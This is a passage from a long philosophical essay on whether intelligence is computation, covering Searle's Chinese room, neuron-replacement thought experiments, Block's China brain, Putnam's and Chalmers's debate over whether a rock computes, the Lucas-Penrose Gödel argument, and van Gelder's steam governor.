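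Then the police arrest you, because you have been giving people expert instructions for building bombs. The pictograms were ancient Egyptian numerals, and each box of about 12,000 cards encoded a word. The first months matched the training in which a language model learns to predict the next word, and the extra card was a grade from a human judge. The police argue that you must have understood, because you put similar words into similar boxes, learned your rules instead of receiving them, and trained on boxes that encoded pictures. You had all these features, which philosophers cite to exempt language models from Searle's argument, but you knew nothing about bombs.

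Brinz claims only that if the argument worked against the older programs, it works against language models too. That seems right, but it means the systems reply also works just as well as before. According to that reply, the sorter may not understand, but the books, the boxes and the sorting together do. The story also leaves out how long the work would take. A network with a hundred billion weights uses each of them roughly once for every word or piece of a word it produces. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than 30,000 years to produce one word. Nobody can picture that process well enough to tell whether it involves understanding.

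Searle objected more to premise 2 than to premise 1. He thought that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think, whatever it was made of. But he denied that running a program is enough to give a machine those powers. He did not deny that a room could solve problems. If somebody passes in a new mathematical puzzle and the right proof comes out, the system has solved the puzzle, but whether it understood the proof is still in dispute.

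### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn answered Searle in 1980 with a thought experiment about a brain. Suppose surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that each reacted to every input exactly as the neuron had. You would presumably go on talking as you do now, but if Searle was right, Pylyshyn remarked, you would at some point stop meaning anything by it. In Arnold Zuboff's short story *The Story of a Brain* (1981), scientists take a man's living brain apart and fit the pieces with devices that supply the signals the missing parts would have sent, and nobody can say at what stage, if any, his experiences end.

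Applied to intelligence, the argument runs as follows.

1. A device other than a living neuron could do everything that a neuron does to the rest of the brain.
2. If such a device took a neuron's place, the rest of the brain would carry on as before, and so would the person's reasoning.
3. Surgeons could repeat the swap until no neurons were left.
4. So a brain made entirely of such devices would reason as well as the original.

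A critic who accepts that the device is possible will find the rest of the argument hard to reject. Replacing one neuron with the device leaves the signals to the other neurons unchanged, so they respond as before, and repeating the replacement adds no new kind of change. A critic who thinks that the brain could not reason once every neuron had been replaced must therefore deny that anything but a neuron could do a neuron's whole job.

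The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, quoted in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* (Brinz, 2026), argues that a perfect equivalent of a neuron would have to be "something more like a duplicate". It would be very different from the electronic parts that replace a patient's neurons in the thought experiment. Neurons respond to hormones as well as to impulses. They also change with experience, so chips that copied only their current responses would leave the patient unable to learn.

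The usual reply is that the copy need not be perfect. Neurons are noisy, and people lose some throughout life without losing the ability to reason, so a device whose errors are smaller than a neuron's own variation should be good enough. This is persuasive if the errors are random, but small errors in the same direction could add up over the roughly 86 billion replacements a human brain would need. We need real experiments, not a thought experiment, to find out how much of a neuron's activity matters for reasoning.

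David Chalmers used the same procedure in the 1990s to argue about consciousness. He supposed that digital chips replace the neurons and asked what happens to the patient's experience. If it disappeared, it would either vanish with a single swap, which seems arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it faded, she would at some stage have only a dull trace of red but sincerely describe a vivid one, because her chips would produce the same words as her neurons would have. She would reason perfectly well but be wrong about nearly everything she felt. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded her experience must stay the same.

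A critic can accept everything about the patient's reasoning and reject this last part. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers can reply that these people are confused in other ways too, and that his patient isn't. But the case guarantees that she would say the same things whether or not her experience had faded, so nothing she says could tell us whether it had.

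### When a simulation is the real thing

Searle argued that a computer simulation of a mind is not a mind, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. This comparison holds only for some processes, because simulating others produces the same result as the original. A computer simulating a pocket calculator gives correct sums, and one simulating a chess player can win a game of chess.

Brinz's 2026 paper gives a test for whether a system duplicates something or only simulates it. He treats a scientific model as mathematics with an interpretation, which specifies what the variables measure and which physical processes change them. A system simulates something if its measurable states can be matched, moment by moment, with the states in the mathematics. To duplicate it, the system must also have the properties the variables stand for and change through the processes the model describes.

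His example is a model of a forest fire on a grid, in which each square is empty, holds a tree or holds a burning tree. At each step, burning trees become empty squares and any trees next to them catch fire. A laptop can run this model, using pairs of tiny capacitors (components that store electric charge) to represent the squares. Nothing burns, so the laptop only simulates the fire. Students could instead put candles on a chessboard and light and remove them according to the rules. The candles really burn, but the fire spreads because the students light them, so this too is a simulation. If the students set out matches so close together that one lights the next, they have duplicated the fire in the respects that the model covers.

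A system can duplicate something under one model and not under another. An artificial heart of metal and ceramic duplicates a heart if the model is about pumping blood. A heart that researchers print from human cells, but that cannot pump, duplicates it only if the model is about anatomy or the immune system. To say whether a machine duplicates the brain's intelligence, we therefore need to know which of the brain's properties matter for intelligence. Brinz works out what one detailed model of the brain would require, including spiking voltages, ion transport, and synapses that respond to dopamine. He notes that engineers have met nearly every requirement, though with different devices. But if intelligence is an ability, as pumping is, most of these requirements might be irrelevant.

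Computation is a special case, because it doesn't depend on the material. A logic gate that uses magnets duplicates one that uses voltages if the outputs depend on the inputs in the same way. Still, Brinz concludes that a digital computer only simulates a neural network it runs. He argues that in a duplicate, some physical quantity must rise and fall in proportion to each activation and weight, whereas a digital computer stores these numbers in a code. In the usual format, the code for 1.0 contains seven ones and the code for 2.0 contains only one, so doubling a weight can reduce the number of charged capacitors from seven to one. The capacitors for two connected units are also in no closer contact than those for two unconnected units.

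A network of wooden levers, strings and pulleys does pass this test, because the levers move in proportion to the activations. Small networks on chips that store each weight as an electrical resistance might pass too. Brinz considers the objection that a computer's numbers are a higher-level property of the machine, as temperature is of a gas. He replies that temperatures have a natural order, while the numbers depend on a convention that we could change. Someone might answer that we couldn't change it without rebuilding the machine, because its arithmetic circuits treat the code for 2.0 as twice the code for 1.0, whatever we call them.

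The outcome of this argument matters little for intelligence. If the wooden network and the digital one have the same weights and are given the same problem, they will reach the same answer through the same sequence of activations, and it would be odd to say that only the wooden one had solved the problem. Brinz's distinction matters more for premise 5, because someone who claims that the brain works like a certain network has to say whether local contact between the parts is one of the relevant similarities.

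In the same 1981 paper, Block imagined a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body. He thought it would not be intelligent, because it would only be calculating paths "so as to mimic your doing philosophy". Functionalists should disagree, because a detailed enough simulation, unlike the lookup table, contains states that affect one another as your neurons and beliefs do. If it produced a new and sound argument, no programmer would have thought of that argument first.

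### Whether the argument reaches consciousness

Block's best-known argument against functionalism, from 1978, concerns experience. Suppose everyone in China agrees to act out the workings of one brain for an hour. Each person plays the part of a neuron, passing signals by two-way radio. Satellites display the state of the whole system, which controls an artificial body. If functionalism is true of every mental state, the nation as a whole should be able to feel pain, separately from anything its citizens feel, which Block found very hard to believe.

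The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that the nation would have a mind. Defenders of his view add that a single neuron feels nothing either, so the nation could feel pain even if no citizen felt it. Block replies that each of us knows from our own case that brains produce experience, however puzzling that is, but nobody has a comparable reason to believe that a nation does. The dispute has made little progress since, because it rests on what people find credible.

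Whether the nation is intelligent is a different question from whether it feels pain. If the artificial body learns a new game and wins, the system has learned the game. People may dislike calling a nation intelligent, but to deny it they would have to point to something it couldn't do. Doubts about its pain can't rest on a missing ability, since the artificial body would wince and complain exactly as a person does.

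In 2026 Block and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* against consciousness in silicon. According to the neuroscientist Steve Fleming's *Unconscious by default?* (2026), they distinguish intelligence from consciousness, challenge computational functionalism, and appeal to theories on which consciousness depends on the material a system is made of. They conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it is, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not conscious. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues more specifically that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms.

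Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist who agrees that today's systems are not conscious, thinks the three go too far in their claims about future ones. In *Could AI become conscious?* (2026), he argues that the difference between intelligence and consciousness is a good reason not to infer one from the other, but is not evidence about whether later systems might be conscious. He also objects that their article offers only two choices: the right kind of digital computation is enough for consciousness, or consciousness needs living material. He defends a third, which he calls "non-computational functionalism".

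Mitchell's examples come from neuroscience. Researchers can describe how a circuit of neurons adds up evidence until the total reaches a threshold, or combines signals from the senses with a prediction. They write equations for these operations and simulate them on digital computers, but they don't suppose that the brain performs them as a series of separate logical steps. One can therefore define mental states by such operations without thinking that the brain is a digital computer or that those states require living cells. Piccinini had already pointed out that functionalism does not imply computationalism, and Mitchell relies on this distinction to leave open the possibility of conscious machines.

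Mitchell also asks what is special about living material. The *Nature* article mentions electrochemical synapses, electromagnetic fields, metabolism and the way organisms maintain themselves, but he finds hardly any evidence there that any of these matters for consciousness. This is a fair complaint, though his alternative has a similar gap. A digital computer can plainly add up evidence to a threshold. If such operations are enough for experience, he still has to explain whether a digital machine that performs them has it, and if not, what the brain's way of performing them adds.

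Fleming's criticism is more of a problem for anyone who treats intelligence and consciousness separately. He notes that Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence very broadly, as "doing, or performing functions". On that definition, any capacity that scientists can measure in a machine is evidence of intelligence, and none could ever be evidence of consciousness. But research on human consciousness has progressed by studying functions, such as the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Fleming also finds it arbitrary to suppose that biology might be essential for consciousness but not for planning or imagination. He argues that experiments should determine whether any of these depends on biological detail.

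He is right that the broad definition settles too much in advance. The narrower working definition leaves room for other functions that might be evidence of experience. It also gives a non-arbitrary reason for treating the two cases differently. If a machine plans as well as a person, then it can plan, and whatever biology contributes to planning in people was not essential. But a machine's behaving as though it were in pain leaves open whether it feels anything.

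Some people who think that consciousness needs biology cannot separate the two questions in this way. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes two versions of the view. In the first, computers cannot match even the broad abilities of conscious animals, so anyone who holds it should also doubt that a computer could be fully intelligent. In the second, a computer could match all those abilities and still feel nothing, because experience requires some fine-grained process that computers lack. He reads Searle as holding the second and Block as exploring both.

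Someone who holds the second version can accept premise 1 for intelligence and reject it for consciousness without contradiction. They can believe, for example, that the Chinese nation could win at chess but not have a headache.

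## What it is for a physical system to compute

Premise 2 is that the organisation that makes a system intelligent is computational, so its meaning depends on what counts as computing. If rocks compute in the same way as brains, calling the brain a computer does not help explain why brains think and rocks don't.

### Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

The Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, works on a tape of squares, each blank or holding a symbol. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and for each combination of state and symbol, its table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

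A machine with three states can add numbers written as tally marks. To add 2 and 3, it starts with two marks, a blank square and three marks. In its first state, the machine moves right until it reaches the blank, writes a mark there and enters its second state. It then moves right past the last mark, steps back one square and enters its third state. In that state it erases one mark and stops, leaving five marks.

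The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by rote, given enough paper and time. Logicians in the 1930s defined rote calculation in several quite different ways, and all their definitions covered the same functions, which is strong evidence for the thesis.

The Church-Turing thesis does not imply that a computer could simulate a brain. Jack Copeland, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, quotes several philosophers who thought it did, including Searle and the Churchlands. The thesis is about what people can compute by following rules, and a physical process may do things that no rule-follower could. For example, no Turing machine can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will eventually stop. Nobody has built a device that can, but Copeland regards it as an open question whether physics allows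 one, or whether neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute.

Even a perfect computer simulation of the brain would not show that the brain computes, just as simulating the weather does not show that the atmosphere computes. In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) concludes that the Church–Turing thesis does not support computationalism, which is a hypothesis about brains and so needs evidence from studying them.

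### The rock and the wall

In the 1960s Putnam proposed that a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that each physical change matches a computational step. This seems reasonable for a laptop, whose voltages we pair with 0s and 1s. But in 1988 Putnam argued that this definition requires so little that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

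Consider a machine with two states, 0 and 1, that takes no input and switches state at every step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* compares it with a rock warming in the morning sun. The example below pairs the machine's states with illustrative temperatures of the rock.

| Time | Rock's temperature | Paired state |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 10°C | 0 |
| 7:00 | 11°C | 1 |
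| 8:00 | 12°C | 0 |
| 9:00 | 13°C | 1 |

The rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, as the machine does, so by the simple definition it is running the machine's program.

Putnam's proof extends this to every finite automaton without inputs, which is a machine with finitely many states, each of which determines the next. Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect an ordinary object, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Someone can therefore pair the object's first state with the automaton's first state, its second with the second, and so on, without running out of physical states or using one twice.

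If the automaton has inputs and outputs, a rock no longer counts as implementing it, because the rock doesn't produce the right outputs. But Putnam argued that any system that does produce the right outputs also has the right inner states, under some pairing of its physical states with the automaton's states. Block's lookup table would then have the same functional organisation as the person whose conversation it copies, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism.

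In his 1990 address *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He argued that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) applies the same reasoning to consciousness, arguing that rocks, clouds and rivers could be conscious if computational structure were enough for consciousness.

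### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a physical system implements an automaton only if it would make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise as well as in those that did. If the automaton goes from state 0 to state 1, any physical state paired with 0, however the system reached it, must cause the system to enter one paired with 1.

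The rock fails this test. If a cloud covered the sun at seven and the rock stayed at 11 degrees for another hour, a 1 would follow a 1, which never happens in the machine. The rock's temperature rose because of the sun, not because the rock had been one degree cooler an hour earlier.

Chalmers also requires the pairing to cover states the system never entered. Suppose the machine had two more states, 2 and 3, each leading to the other. A run that starts in 0 never reaches them, but they are still part of the machine. Putnam's method pairs only the states that actually occurred, so nothing in the rock corresponds to 2 or 3.

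However, Chalmers found that these requirements are easy to meet. He proved that a rock, or any other object, implements every automaton without inputs if it has a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes each sequence reliable, and each setting of the dial supplies a new sequence for the automaton's states not yet covered.

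Adding inputs does not solve the problem, because a device that has a dial and records all its inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behavior. If such a device answered 0 to every number, it would count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless.

Chalmers therefore also required each part of the machine to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another as the machine's rule specifies. Suppose a machine has two parts, X and Y, each either 0 or 1. At each step, X takes Y's previous value and Y takes the opposite of X's previous value. With X written first, the machine goes from 00 to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00. Labelling the rock's four temperatures 00, 01, 11 and 10 is no longer enough. The rock would also need separate regions for X and Y, such as its left and right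 halves, that respond to each other according to the rule. Heat passes between the halves, but neither half takes on the opposite of the other's earlier value, so the rock does not implement the machine even if its temperatures occur in the right order.

A neural network has this form, since each unit is a part whose next activation depends on the units connected to it. The more parts a computation has, the more such conditions a system must satisfy to implement it, and the less likely a wall is to satisfy them by chance.

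Chalmers acknowledges two flaws in the definition. A system in which every part recorded the states of all the others at every step would still count as implementing any rule. With three parts, though, it would grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger in 100 steps, so no such system could exist for long. A strict reading of the definition would also exclude ordinary computers, because they often move data around in memory, so a component of the computation may have no fixed place in the machine.

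Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects to the appeal to what a system would have done under other conditions. Tim Maudlin raised a related worry in 1989, asking how blocking an unused connection could change what a system experiences. This is a serious problem for theories of consciousness but much less of one for premise 2, because being able to solve problems is largely a matter of what one would do with problems one hasn't yet met.

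Even on this definition the rock computes something, as Chalmers accepts. This is not a problem for premise 2 as long as its defenders can say which computation makes a system intelligent.

### Searle's deeper objection

Searle conceded that a tighter definition of computation would probably rule out his example of a wall that computes. But his main point was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 or a 0. People assign those symbols, so in his view computation exists only relative to an observer, whereas hearts would pump blood even if nobody described them.

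A simple circuit shows the force and the limits of this objection. Suppose its output is 7 volts if both inputs are at 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts counts as 1 and 4 volts as 0, the circuit computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. With the labels swapped, it computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is. Nothing in the circuit makes either labelling the correct one. But no consistent relabelling of high and low voltage makes it an adder, so there are objective facts about what it can compute.

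Shagrir argues that one system can implement several different complex automata at the same time. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind, such a system might have several minds. Chalmers accepts that a powerful computer running two AI programs might have two minds. This is harder to accept when the two automata differ only in how someone groups the system's voltages.

### Functions and representations

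Under Piccinini's mechanistic account, only some physical systems compute. It defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process vehicles by a rule. A vehicle is whatever carries the values, such as a voltage or a row of beads. The rule must depend only on differences within the vehicle, such as high or low voltage, and not on what the vehicle is made of. An abacus meets these conditions, but a rock does not because its parts have no functions. A stomach has a function, but it does not compute because its function is to break down food, which depends on particular chemicals.

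Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, Chalmers's definition implies that it correctly implements some other function, whereas Piccinini can say that it is supposed to add and has failed.

A drawback of the mechanistic account of computation is that it has to explain what gives a system its function. A calculator's function comes from its designers, but nobody designed the brain. Its functions might come from evolution or from what its parts contribute to survival, and philosophers disagree about this. In *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, Maley attacks another part of the account, the idea that computation does not depend on the material of its vehicles (the physical states it manipulates). He points out that the idea can mean two different things and concludes that the account fails.

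The semantic account adds a different condition, that a system computes only if its states represent something. Jerry Fodor put it as "no computation without representation". Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because their states represent things, whereas rocks and stomachs don't compute. This account might also decide whether the circuit computes AND or OR, if what its voltages represent determines which one counts as 1.

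It is hard to say which representations count. In an earlier paper, *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), Shagrir pointed out that a stomach's contents carry information about what its owner has eaten, whether or not anyone looks, but a chess program's symbols stand for chess positions only because people use them that way. Counting only representations that don't depend on observers would therefore include the stomach and exclude the chess computer. He concluded that being a computer is partly a matter of perspective. That would raise a problem for premise 2, because states that have meaning only when an intelligent being interprets them cannot explain what makes that being intelligent.

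There is still no agreed account. Neal Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024 that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of a computation as the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this test too, because a temperature of 12 degrees shows that this is the second 0 in the sequence, which the symbol 0 alone does not show. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) instead requires that the system itself be organised to read and write its states, so that the computation does not exist only in an observer's description. In *Computation in Context* (2024), Curtis-Trudel accepts for the sake of argument that every physical system implements every computation, and argues that claims about computation can still be informative once the context fixes a way of regarding the system.

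The triviality problem also arises in research on artificial networks. To find out which procedure a trained network follows, researchers match its activations to the steps of a candidate procedure, then change the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and colleagues, who proved under fairly mild assumptions that any network can match any procedure if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. The test therefore distinguishes between procedures only if researchers restrict the matchings they allow. The paper suggests that the restriction might come from what the activations represent. The problem also affects premise 6, since an explanation that fits every network does not explain any of them.

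### Digital, analogue and neural computation

A digital computer works on strings of separate symbols, and what it does depends on the symbols and their order. An analogue computer works on quantities that vary continuously. Engineers in the 1950s used analogue computers to solve differential equations, for instance by building a circuit in which one voltage was the running total of another.

Whether the brain is a digital computer, an analogue computer or neither is a separate question from whether it computes. Some critics argue that the brain can't be a computer because its processes are continuous. Piccinini, in *The Resilience of Computationalism*, answers that "analogue" has two senses. In the loose sense it covers anything that continuous quantities can describe, including the weather and the circuits of a digital computer. In the strict sense it means working like an analogue computer,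 which brains probably don't, because neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that either happen or don't.

The spikes don't form strings of digits either. A digital computer works in discrete steps, but mainstream studies of the brain have found no such steps. A neuron's firing rate varies by degrees, and the timing of its spikes can matter as well. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar concluded in 2013 that neural computation is a third kind, neither digital nor analogue.

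Piccinini also rejects the argument that the brain can't compute because many of its signals are chemical. Engineers can build computers from chemical reactions, and a laptop computes even though some of the processes inside it, such as cooling, are not part of its computation. A critic would have to show that the brain's chemical processes are not computational and that they occur at the level where the brain supposedly computes.

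If neural computation is a third kind, premise 5 is harder to defend, because most artificial networks pass on numbers in regular steps and run on digital hardware.

### Evidence that brains compute

The ability to do long division by following rules is weak evidence that people's brains compute. Shagrir distinguishes such deliberate calculation, which a person is aware of and controls, from computation in the processes that underlie all thinking, including dreaming. Someone could calculate deliberately even if those underlying processes were not computations.

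The signals themselves provide better evidence. Light, sound and pressure all reach the brain as spikes, and Piccinini and Bahar argued that the brain's further processing depends mainly on the rate and timing of the spikes. Signals in other materials could have the same rates and timing, so neural signals seem to meet the mechanistic account's condition on vehicles. The neuroscientist Romain Brette does not accept the further claim that the spikes are a code for the brain to process.

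The brain circuit that controls eye movements is a clear example of a circuit that appears to compute. To turn the eyes, the brain sends a signal that indicates how fast they should move. To hold the eyes in their new position, the eye muscles need a steady signal that indicates that position. Neurons in the brainstem produce the second signal by adding up the first over time. When this circuit is damaged, the eyes drift back towards the centre after each movement.

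This circuit does well on all three accounts. Its output depends on its input in a regular way, including for movements the person hasn't made. It has a function that it can fail to perform. Its signals plausibly represent speed and position. Adding up speed over time gives the change in position, and the signals are related in the same way. Shagrir thinks this kind of match explains why computational theories work so well in neuroscience.

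Nobody has traced a person's reasoning through a new problem in comparable detail. Piccinini defends only a weaker claim than premise 2, that neural computation is a necessary and important part of the explanation of most cognition. The philosopher Mark Sprevak warned him that computationalism would no longer be very interesting if computation turned out to explain only a few minor abilities.

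## Arguments that intelligence is not computation

Some critics of premise 2 argue that people can do things no computation can do. If they are right, a network running on a computer could never fully match a person. Others argue only that computation is a poor description of what brains do. Their argument would undermine premise 5, but an artificial network could still be intelligent.

### Gödel's theorem

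In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the British philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) argued that a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 proves that minds are not machines.

Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all exact enough that a machine could check every step. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, that means "This sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved G, it could also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which is what G means, so G is true.

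Lucas's argument runs as follows.

1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements of arithmetic that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's sentence G as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add G to the machine as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new sentence of the same kind. Turing had already objected that someone who outdoes one machine in this way has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas replied that his opponent must first name one particular machine as the model of the mind, and that he then has to find a gap only in that one. The physicist Roger Penrose defended and extended the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind*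 (1994), and concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate.

The problem is premise 3. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, G is true, and a machine can prove this too. To assert G itself, a person must know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, and people have no general method for establishing that such systems are consistent. The first version of set theory seemed obviously correct until logicians found contradictions in it around 1900. A formal system that captured everything a mathematician might accept would be far harder to check, because it would be enormous and nobody has written it down.

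When people have good reason to think a system is consistent, a machine can often reason the same way. For example, a program that works from the standard axioms of set theory can prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and so can prove its Gödel sentence, G.

Lucas anticipated the objection about consistency. Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system can prove anything, whereas people are selective and withdraw one side of a contradiction when they notice it. He thought this entitled a mind to assert its own consistency on informal grounds. But people who correct the contradictions they notice may still hold others they haven't noticed.

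A machine could follow the same policy. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed one that accepts some unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that the rules for accepting and dropping statements are still rules, so Gödel's method applies to them. But in its usual form, the method needs a mechanical way to list everything the machine accepts, and there may be no such way to list the statements that Rogers's machine will never withdraw.

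C. H. Whiteley made a simpler reply in 1962, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but everybody else can see that it is true. Nobody would conclude from this that other people's minds are of a different kind from his.

Penrose's 1994 book contains a version meant to avoid these problems. He derives a contradiction from the assumptions that a mathematician is a particular machine and that she knows her methods never lead to false theorems. Chalmers replied that the second assumption causes the contradiction, because anyone who is certain of their own soundness and can reason about their own beliefs in the ordinary way will contradict themselves, whether or not they are a machine.

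According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, a sound version of the argument would show that people could not, even in principle, build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. That would include neural networks on digital computers, because rules fix every step of their computation. Lucas allowed that a very complex artificial system might come to have "a mind of its own", but only if nobody could explain its operation by the operation of its parts anymore. A neural network on a digital computer does not meet that condition at any size.

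Even so, the gap between people and machines would be narrow. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in most respects, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is almost trivial. A network could solve new problems, learn and reason very well, and so meet the working definition of intelligence, without ever being able to prove its own G.

### The steam governor

In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed a different picture of the mind, based on a device from the Industrial Revolution. Steam engines drove spinning machines through a flywheel, which had to turn at a constant speed even though the engine's load and boiler pressure kept changing. Keeping the speed constant meant adjusting a throttle valve, which controlled how much steam reached the engine. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, describes the two solutions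 to this problem that van Gelder compared.

A computational governor would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. The governor that James Watt used has no such steps. The flywheel turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

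The movement of the arms follows an equation. If θ is their angle from the vertical and ω is the speed of the engine, then

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt).

The left side is the acceleration of the angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the spinning, where n relates the engine's speed to the spindle's. The second is the pull of gravity, g, on arms of length l. The third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging forever. The arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, given by cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle turns 50 times a minute, and about 60 degrees when it turns 60 times a minute.

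The angle of the arms in turn affects the engine's speed through the valve. Van Gelder used the term "coupling" for this relation, in which each of two systems continually affects how the other changes.

Tim van Gelder argued that the mind may be a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change together over time, rather than a system that computes. His first premise is that Watt's governor controls a steam engine without representing its speed or calculating anything. His second is that thinking resembles governing, because both involve constant interaction with changing surroundings.

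An obvious objection to the first premise is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder answered that the angle is both a cause and an effect of the speed, and that the two match only while the engine is running steadily, which is when it least needs a governor. In 1998, William Bechtel argued that the angle does represent the speed, because the governor uses the angle as a measure of the speed.

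Even if van Gelder is right about the governor, a system can be both dynamical and computational. Eliasmith (1997) points out in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind* that van Gelder reserves the word "computational" for systems that manipulate symbols, as Newell and Simon's programs did. Most researchers use it more broadly. Connectionists describe their networks with the mathematics of dynamical systems and also say the networks compute. Van Gelder's main psychological example was a model by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, in which a preference for each option builds up over time. Eliasmith notes that Busemeyer and Townsend themselves described the model as computations that a neural system performs.

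In 2007 Randall Beer and two colleagues described a single system in both ways. They used simulated evolution to produce small neural circuits that could learn whether to approach or avoid a smell, and relearn when the rule changed. Continuous equations described how each circuit's activity drifted towards one stable pattern or another. By sampling the activity at intervals, they also extracted a table of states and transitions, like the one for Block's drinks machine, that summarised how the circuit moved between those patterns.

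Van Gelder's argument gives little reason to doubt that a neural network could be intelligent, because he counted connectionist networks as dynamical systems and took no position on whether digital computers could think. It is a stronger objection to premise 5, because it adds a reason to doubt that networks updating in regular steps work the way the brain does.

### Coping with a world nobody can model

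The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that computers cannot match human intelligence because the world is too complex to compute. Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) restates their main argument in numbered steps, paraphrased below.

1. There are complex systems that no computation can model well enough for people to predict or control them reliably.
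2. People cope with the world.
3. If our brains are computers, we can cope only by computing good models of some of those complex systems.
4. So our brains are not computers.

These systems include the weather, markets, societies and living things. They gain and lose parts, they exchange energy with their surroundings, and many of them are chaotic, which means that a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one. A simple example of chaos is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). After ten steps, x is about 0.04 if it started at 0.300, but about 0.62 if it started at 0.301.

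Any computer can apply this rule, so being chaotic doesn't make a system uncomputable. Chaos makes a system hard to predict when its starting point can't be measured exactly. Simon still grants premise 1 for the sake of argument, and adds that approximations are often good enough. For example, the equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution, yet NASA has collected samples from an asteroid about 200 million miles away and brought them back to Earth.

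He objects that "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone with reliable models of the weather and the markets would, premise 2 is false. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street on a particular afternoon a month from now. People who have to plan that far ahead pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella, and most people who invest in shares do worse than the market. If coping means muddling through as people do, premise 3 is false, because that doesn't require a model of the whole system. Much of it relies on rules of thumb, which are easy to compute.

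Landgrebe and Smith also argue that the brain is itself one of these complex systems, so no computer can emulate it faithfully, and therefore it cannot be a computer. Simon replies that this confuses copying a particular brain with producing the same kind of ability. It may be impossible to build a machine that makes every choice a particular person would make. The same is true of an artificial network whose exact weights are unknown, since a slightly stronger connection could change one decision and everything that follows from it. But a machine could have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any particular person.

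Simon compares this with the SP-1200, a 1980s sampler and drum machine. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but the records people made with it were still music.

Simon's reply shows only that this argument fails to rule out that the brain computes. If the coping argument were sound, it would also count against artificial networks, because it implies that no computer can deal with the world as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith accept that implication, and they also argued that machines would not master human language. But language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and whatever they lack, they did not need a complete model of society to do so.

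### Brains without a user

Romain Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* (2026) argues against calling the brain a computer at all, because nobody engineered it. *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, contains his argument about programming.

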